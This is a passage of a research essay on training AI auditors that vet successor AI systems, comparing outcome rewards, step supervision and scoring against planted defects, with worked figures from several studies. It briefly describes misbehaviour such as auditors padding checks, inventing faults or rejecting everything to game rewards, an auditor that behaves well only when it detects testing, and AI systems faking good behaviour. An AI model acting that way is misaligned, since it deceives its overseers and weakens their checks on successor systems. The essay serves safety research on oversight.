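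Now suppose the successor has already passed the strong test described earlier, which lowered its chance of being defective from 5% to under 0.3%. If the two tests make independent mistakes, an alarm from the new check raises that chance to only about 10%. The auditor should still approve, so the check is useless because no result can change the verdict. In both cases the auditor runs the same command, and will usually get the same clean result and write the same sentence about it. Unlike 3 × 4 = 12 in a mathematical solution, which is correct wherever it appears, the check's value depends on what the auditor already knows.

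Jia and colleagues' work offers a precise way to express this difference. The advantage of a step is the expected final result after taking it, minus the expected final result if the agent carries on as usual from the same point. They prove that rewarding each step by its advantage leads to the same best behaviour as rewarding the outcome, whereas rewarding it by the expected final result alone can lead to worse behaviour. Under advantage rewards, an auditor that already has strong evidence would earn nothing for a redundant check or for padding.

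Estimating the advantage of a check is the difficult part. A researcher could restart an audit many times from the same point, with and without the check, and compare the results. If every restart used the same sound successor, the check would never look useful, since approval is right anyway. The restarts have to cover successors that looked the same up to that point, including the defective ones. Among 1,000 of these with a 5% defect rate, the check would catch 40 defects, raise 19 false alarms, and make no difference for the other 941.

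This also brings results back into the step reward, which MONA is meant to prevent. A supervisor who rewards checks by how trial runs turn out gives the auditor a reason to influence those runs, as the loan model influenced its frozen copy. A supervisor who relies on judgement alone avoids this, but has to guess what the check would have found. People may guess well for familiar defects, but Recchia and colleagues call it an open question whether models that learn to judge steps in mathematics, where mistakes are fairly clear, can also find mistakes in medicine, law or biology. Auditing new kinds of successor is probably closer to medicine than to mathematics. The supervisor can avoid guessing only by already knowing which defects are there, which usually means planting them.

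## Scoring auditors against known defects

Planting a defect in the successor gives the audit a known right answer, so the auditor's reward doesn't have to depend on the successor's later results or on someone's opinion of each step of the audit.

Software engineers have long tested their tests against known defects. In 1978, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward described what became known as mutation testing. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, such as "greater than" replaced by "greater than or equal to". It then runs the program's tests on each copy, called a mutant. If any test fails, the tests have "killed" that mutant.

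mutation score = mutants killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

Equivalent mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test could kill them, and the score excludes them. If a tool makes 200 mutants, 10 are equivalent and the tests kill 152, the score is 152/190, or 80%. The score measures the tests' sensitivity to small artificial faults. Tests that failed every program would kill every mutant, so engineers first confirm that the original passes.

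The method assumes that most programmers' mistakes are small departures from a correct program, and that tests that catch small faults will also catch most larger ones. Both assumptions are less reliable for successors because, for example, a password can leak even when every line of code does what its author intended.

Planting defects also makes rare failures common enough to train on. A catastrophic defect, such as leaking passwords, that occurs naturally in one successor in 1,000 can appear in half of the training cases without exposing any real passwords.

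### Why an empty audit stops paying

Suppose an auditor gains 1 point for a right verdict, loses 1 for a wrong one, and loses 0.05 for the computing a careful audit uses. The table shows the average reward for four auditors. The discerning and random auditors make errors at the same rates as before. In the first column, the auditor instead gains 1 point for each defective successor it rejects, and only the computing is deducted.

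| Auditor | Only catches count, half defective | Both errors penalised, half defective | Both errors penalised, 5% defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Rejects everything | 0.50 | 0 | −0.90 |
| Rejects 6% at random | 0.03 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Discerning | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.89 |

If auditors are rewarded only for catching defects, their best strategy is to reject every successor. If missed defects and false rejections are both penalised and half of the successors are defective, the average reward before any deduction for computing is exactly Youden's index (the rate of catching defects minus the rate of false rejections). An auditor whose verdict doesn't depend on whether the successor is defective therefore averages zero, however often it rejects and however long its log is.

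At the natural defect rate of 5%, the same rewards slightly favour approving everything. Giving more weight to verdicts on defective successors can correct this without planting defects. If those verdicts count for 10 points and verdicts on sound successors for about 0.53, the average score is again Youden's index. But applying these weights still requires someone to find out which successors are defective.

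### A code reviewer trained on inserted bugs

In an early use of planted defects with language models, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. They checked that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers didn't strictly enforce this rule.

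The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing which bug a good critique should mention. A reward model learned to predict their rankings, and a critic called CriticGPT learned, through reinforcement learning, to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. The planted bug gave the contractors something definite to look for, so it influenced the reward only indirectly, through their rankings.

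CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than contractors who typically spent 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred the AI critiques to human ones 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues also trained critics on only unaltered code, and these did far worse on both inserted and natural bugs in an automated evaluation. The researchers suspect that raters disagreed more when they had no known bug to refer to. These results are evidence that practice on planted defects can carry over to natural ones, although a person had already noticed the natural bugs used in the test.

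False alarms remained a problem. Critics that invented more bugs also caught more real ones, partly because a long list of complaints is more likely to include the right one. The researchers could adjust the balance between invented bugs and real ones caught by favouring longer or shorter critiques, but they didn't know which balance would be best for training other models.

### When the verdict is right for the wrong reason

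An auditor that rejects a leaking successor for being slow still gets full marks for its verdict. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, ran into this problem when they trained a model to mark mathematical proofs. Experts had given each proof a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the model's reward was:

1 − |model's score − expert's score|

The faults in these proofs were natural, not planted. When a proof was flawed, the checker could earn the full reward by giving the right score, even if it invented the flaw it reported. The researchers trained a second checker to rate whether the reported faults existed and justified the score, and multiplied the first checker's reward by that rating. The average quality rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. But the second checker also supplied these ratings, so part of the gain may have come from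 the first checker learning to write analyses that the second rated highly.

A planted defect makes the second check easier because whoever planted it has recorded what is wrong. But an auditor that reports a different fault may still be right, since the successor could also have defects that nobody planted.

Shao and colleagues then trained a model to write proofs and assess its own work, which is close to an agent auditing a successor it built. Before this training, the model tended to call its proofs correct even when the separate checker easily found flaws. The reward gave 76% of the weight to the proof and 24% to the self-assessment. If the proof was worthless, the model got 0.24 for admitting it and 0 for claiming the proof was perfect. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment got 1, so the model had more to gain from fixing a flawed proof than from admitting the flaws.

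The weak point is how the researchers labelled proofs in the last two rounds of training, when a program replaced the human experts. The program collected many analyses of each proof, used further checks to test any reported faults, and labelled the proof correct if no analysis found a legitimate fault. The researchers say that these labels agreed well with experts' judgements. But if every checker missed a flaw, the program would still label the proof correct, and a later checker that found the flaw would lose reward for reporting it.

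### Learning when to look

Unlike the DeepSeek checker, which only has to read a proof, an auditor often has to run something. In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a model, the judge, to assess whether another agent had completed a task on a computer. The judge lists what must be true for the task to have succeeded and marks each item as satisfied, violated or unresolved. A second model, the probe, can then inspect the live computer to settle the unresolved items. The researchers trained only the judge, so any improvement had to come from its choice of checks and its decisions about when to stop.

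If the judge doesn't use the probe, it earns more for a correct verdict and loses more for a wrong one. Failing to reach a verdict gets the lowest reward. The judge therefore has a reason to probe when it is unsure and to stop when it has seen enough. For example, if a task requires notes on every slide of a presentation, the judge can stop after finding one slide without notes, because that is enough to fail the task.

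A 4-billion-parameter judge trained on desktop tasks matched the true outcomes 74.1% of the time on average across desktop, mobile and web tasks. The much larger GPT-5.4, given instructions and a few examples, matched them 68.7% of the time. Preventing the trained judge from probing lowered its accuracy on the desktop tasks from 82.0% to 74.1%, so probing evidently affected its verdicts.

The same reward could still teach an auditor to skip its checks when defects are rare. Suppose a verdict earns 1 if correct and loses 1 if wrong, but only 0.8 either way if the auditor probes first. If probing makes the auditor 95% accurate, its average reward with a probe is 0.72, so it should decide immediately whenever it is more than 86% sure. At a 5% defect rate, it can be 95% sure that a successor is sound without probing. Planting defects in half of the successors lowers that initial confidence to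 50%, which makes probing the better choice.

Later, the judge supplied the rewards for training another agent. Its verdicts matched the true outcomes 81.4% of the time, and it missed 4.6% of real successes (its false-negative rate). If both figures cover the same judgements, at least three-quarters of its errors were approvals of failed attempts, which are usually more dangerous than missed successes when auditing successors.

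### Reviewers that evolve against fixed answers

In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, a new reviewer replaces the current one only if it scores higher on a fixed set of code changes whose correct verdicts are already known. Iacob and colleagues allow these replacements only at set checkpoints, and a single frozen reviewer grades every coder's work between checkpoints.

The comparison allows for small samples. A reviewer with S right verdicts and F wrong ones gets a score equal to the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, a cautious estimate of its true accuracy. A reviewer with 8 right out of 10 scores about 0.53, and one with 70 right out of 100 scores about 0.62, so the second ranks higher despite its lower raw accuracy.

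After replacing a reviewer, the system deletes every record that depended on the old reviewer's grades, because averaging grades from two reviewers would be meaningless. It regrades old work only when the search returns to it. Each checkpoint comes after twice as many evaluations as the last, so even regrading everything at every checkpoint would add at most two regradings per evaluation, on average, over the whole search.

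Iacob and colleagues prove that if each reviewer's estimated score on the fixed set is within η of its true score there, the new reviewer's true score is at most 2η lower than the old one's. With η = 0.03, a replacement could lower accuracy by no more than 6 percentage points. The guarantee doesn't extend to defects outside the set.

The main coding experiment took its known answers from real attempts at 113 programming tasks. Each task supplied one patch that passed the official tests and one that failed. The failing patches were nearly correct, passing 91% of the tests on average. Using real attempts avoids the need to plant defects, but it requires tests good enough to distinguish the two patches.

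#### How much the reviewers contributed

The coders were compared on only 28 held-out tasks. The coder from the search with evolving reviewers solved 23 (82.1%), and the coder from the search without them solved 21 (75.0%). The search with evolving reviewers also used more tokens to find its best coder, 587 million compared with 429 million, and with equal token use the two searches were about level.

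The reviewers' records are a bigger reason for doubt. The best coder appeared after only three replacements, and the three reviewers that had taken over by then together rejected only one of the 41 failing patches they judged during the search. Any benefit from the reviewing task probably came through shared code or by chance, rather than from catching bad patches.

Known answers did eventually select a more discerning reviewer, but a harsh one. Each reviewer in the table judged a different set of patches.

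| Reviewer | Failing patches rejected | Passing patches rejected | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| First replacement | 0% | 4% | −0.04 |
| Third replacement | 7% | 6% | 0.01 |
| Final reviewer | 79% | 65% | 0.14 |

On 337 patches that both the final reviewer and an earlier one had judged, the index rose from 0.04 to 0.28. Unlike earlier reviewers, the final one had a procedure for applying each patch to a scratch copy of the code. The improvement carried over to patches outside the fixed set, which is encouraging for scoring against known answers. But most of the patches the final reviewer rejected passed the tests, because it reviewed far more passing patches than failing ones.

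#### Using past mistakes as new cases

The fixed set can also become out of date as agents learn to produce work that fools their reviewers. In an experiment on scientific papers, a reviewer that never changed ended up accepting all 75 of the AI-written papers used to test the writer. With Iacob and colleagues' remedy, which is to collect the work that displaced reviewers accepted, a later reviewer's score becomes:

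½ × accuracy on good work + ¼ × accuracy on bad work + ¼ × share of the collected work rejected

Approving everything scores ½, and so does rejecting everything, so neither kind of empty review has an advantage.

The collected papers made the reviewer much stricter. Its accuracy and acceptance rate on 100 held-out human papers, half of which had been accepted in real peer review, imply that it rejected 49 of the 50 bad papers and 19 of the 50 good ones. A reviewer from before the change rejected 46 and 12, so the new one caught three more bad papers but also rejected seven more good ones. The new reviewer did treat human and AI-written papers about equally, but some of the collected papers may have deserved acceptance, a risk that planted defects would avoid.

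### Doing without known answers

Known answers take a lot of work to produce, and some tasks don't have any. In *Verify by Doing*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) let an agent and its evaluator improve together on a single task with no scores or labelled examples. The evaluator uses tools to inspect files and application data. A fixed AI reviewer decides whether to adopt a new version of the evaluator by comparing the old and new versions' reports on the same work. It reads the reports in both orders, and the new version replaces the old one only if it wins both times.

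On AutomationBench, a set of 600 office workflows, this method completed 37.0% of the tasks. A version of the Red Queen Gödel Machine without its labelled answers completed 33.7%, and one attempt by the original model completed 22.3%. A search with access to the benchmark's scores reached 42.6%, so this method achieved much of that search's improvement over the original model without known answers.

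But most of that improvement didn't depend on a better evaluator. Making six attempts and letting the original evaluator choose the best already gave 31.2%. When Lin and colleagues kept the evaluator fixed in their full method, the result fell only from 37.0% to 35.4%, and each figure varied by nearly 2 points between runs. The AI judges could also all share a blind spot. A report can cite plenty of evidence and still leave out the check that matters, and the fixed reviewer has no known defect that would reveal the omission.

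### Errors in the answer key

Even where known answers exist, they may be wrong. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which AI agents write programs that check other agents' work, and compares these generated checkers with the official ones that come with benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the generated checkers mostly erred by rejecting correct work, while the official ones more often accepted wrong work. The generated checkers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, all of which should have passed.

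An auditor trained on either kind of answer would learn its bias. If the official tests pass a successor that leaks passwords, the auditor loses reward for rejecting it. If a generated checker accepts only one file layout, the auditor loses reward for approving a sound successor that uses another.

Adding more checks didn't fix the generated checkers' errors. Veritas gives its agents nine principles for writing checks, such as accepting correct work in any form and making each comparison as loose as possible. Without these principles, the agents wrote more checks and rejected more correct work on a set of customer-service tasks. Their agreement with the official verdicts fell from 0.79 to 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An auditor rewarded for each check it ran could also add checks that reject correct work.

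Zhang and colleagues also tested the official checkers before trusting their verdicts. They built attempts that were supposed to pass or fail, including reference solutions, empty attempts and deliberately damaged files. On some benchmarks they also used mutation testing, deleting one check at a time from the official checker to see whether any attempt's verdict changed. For example, if removing the password check changes no verdicts, that set of attempts can't show whether the checker detects password leaks.

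### What planted defects may fail to teach

The most obvious danger is that planted defects won't resemble natural ones. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the bugs their contractors inserted were quite different from the errors that language models make. The inserted bugs were more severe and harder for people to find, so planted defects aren't always too easy. Suppose an auditor catches 90% of defects of the kinds it trained on and 20% of other kinds. If the kinds it trained on make up 60% of the defects that occur in use, it would catch 62% overall but score 90% on a test of planted defects alone.

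An auditor could also learn to recognise the planter's style. McAleese and colleagues checked for this by training models to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models struggled, but larger ones did steadily better, so stronger auditors might find clues that people overlook. A simple control is for the same planter to make harmless edits to sound successors. An auditor that rejects anything the planter has edited would do well if the sound successors were unedited, but its index would fall to zero if they all had harmless edits.

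The auditor may instead notice that it is being tested and behave well only then, as a reward-seeking model might. A stream in which half of all successors are defective is a strong clue. After training, it would be better to plant defects in a few real successors and make sure that none of the altered ones can go into use. If ten of 1,000 successors have planted defects, the discerning auditor should catch about eight and the random one at most one or two. That difference is enough to tell the auditors apart, provided the altered successors look like ordinary ones.

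Some defects can't appear in the training set because nobody has thought of them. Past incidents help, but they cover only failures that somebody noticed. Iacob and colleagues similarly note that their fixed sets keep evaluators accurate but limit them to the judgements in the set. The only way to learn beforehand how well an auditor finds unfamiliar defects is to leave some known ones out of its training and test whether it finds them.

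### Measuring how far care extends

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* proposes a more general form of this test. The essay is about AI systems that would take over nearly all the work of building their successors, including work that people can't check. It suggests varying the quality of human oversight and the length of the tasks during training, then measuring behaviour on longer tasks that are harder to check. Ideally, the results would give a graph of how well the systems behave at each level of difficulty, for each level of oversight in training.

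An auditing task's difficulty could be measured by how long an expert would need to find the defect. Suppose researchers train an auditor on defects that take up to an hour to find. If it catches 80% of one-hour defects, 72% of four-hour ones and 64% of sixteen-hour ones, its sensitivity falls by 8 percentage points each time the difficulty quadruples. If the trend continued, it would catch 56% of 64-hour defects. Training another auditor on four-hour defects would show whether harder practice raises sensitivity at every difficulty or only moves the point where it starts to fall.

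Planting defects makes such a graph possible, because the planter knows the answer even if someone else would need a week to find it. Redwood Research says the main difficulty in judging other kinds of long projects is that checking the work may take people months or years. However, a defect that is slow to find because someone hid it well may be easier for an AI auditor than one that requires a new idea to find.

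The essay also suggests a test for overfitting. Researchers would choose a training method using an evaluation that takes few resources, then measure how much worse the method looks under one that takes more. A large drop would mean they had chosen a method that exploits the first evaluation. However, the proposal mostly assumes that developers have separately dealt with AI systems that deliberately fake good behaviour. If they have not, a smooth curve might show only how well an auditor behaves in experiments.

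### An experiment to compare the methods

An experiment could compare selection on results, supervision of steps and scoring against known defects by using each method to train a separate group of auditors, all starting from the same model. Each auditor would examine proposed versions of a coding agent, run whatever checks its resources allowed, and give a verdict with a reason. Before this training, every group would see the same few dozen worked audits, so that its auditors would run useful checks often enough for training to reinforce them.

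| Group | What earns the reward | Defective successors in training |
|---|---|---|
| Own results | The score of the agent in use after the verdict | 5% |
| Lineage results | The pooled scores of that agent and its descendants | 5% |
| Step approval | An overseer's rating of each check, without seeing results | 5% |
| Planted defects | The right verdict and a correct reason | 50% |
| Results with planted defects | The score of the agent in use after the verdict | 50% |

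The last group is necessary because the planted-defect group both learns from known verdicts and encounters ten times as many defects as the first group. If both groups with planted defects did equally well, the frequency of defects would explain the improvement, and developers could plant defects but score auditors by results.

The groups should get equal resources, counting people's time as well as computing. Planting good defects and rating steps both take skilled work, while testing a lineage mostly uses computing. Giving each group the same number of audits would unfairly favour the methods that rely most on human labour.

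The researchers would divide defects into perhaps ten types, such as crashes, wrong answers, password leaks, tampering with tests and weakened auditing by the successor. They would train the auditors on six types and withhold four, then repeat with different types withheld. A separate team should plant the defects for the final test and make harmless edits to the sound successors. The natural defects in the results groups' training would also have to exclude the withheld types, or those groups would get practice that the others didn't.

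The main measure would be how often each group catches defects of the withheld types, with its threshold set so that it wrongly rejects 5% of sound successors. Otherwise a group could appear more careful just by rejecting more. The researchers should also change the result of a check without changing the successor, to see whether the verdict changes too. If the step-approval group ran twice as many checks as the others but caught no more of the withheld defects, it would have learned to do what the overseer liked to see.

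Two training runs of the same method can produce auditors of different quality, so each group needs several runs, even if each auditor is tested on thousands of successors. If sensitivity varied between runs with a standard deviation of 8 points, detecting a 10-point difference between two methods would take about ten runs of each, or 50 runs for all five groups. Detecting smaller differences would take many more.

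The password leak should be one of the withheld types in at least one round, and it should never affect the coding score. The results groups can't learn about such a leak from their rewards, even if it occurs in training, so catching it would mean they had acquired a habit of checking for more than their results measure. If they missed it but caught withheld crashes, their care would extend to new faults only when those faults resembled ones that had lowered their scores.
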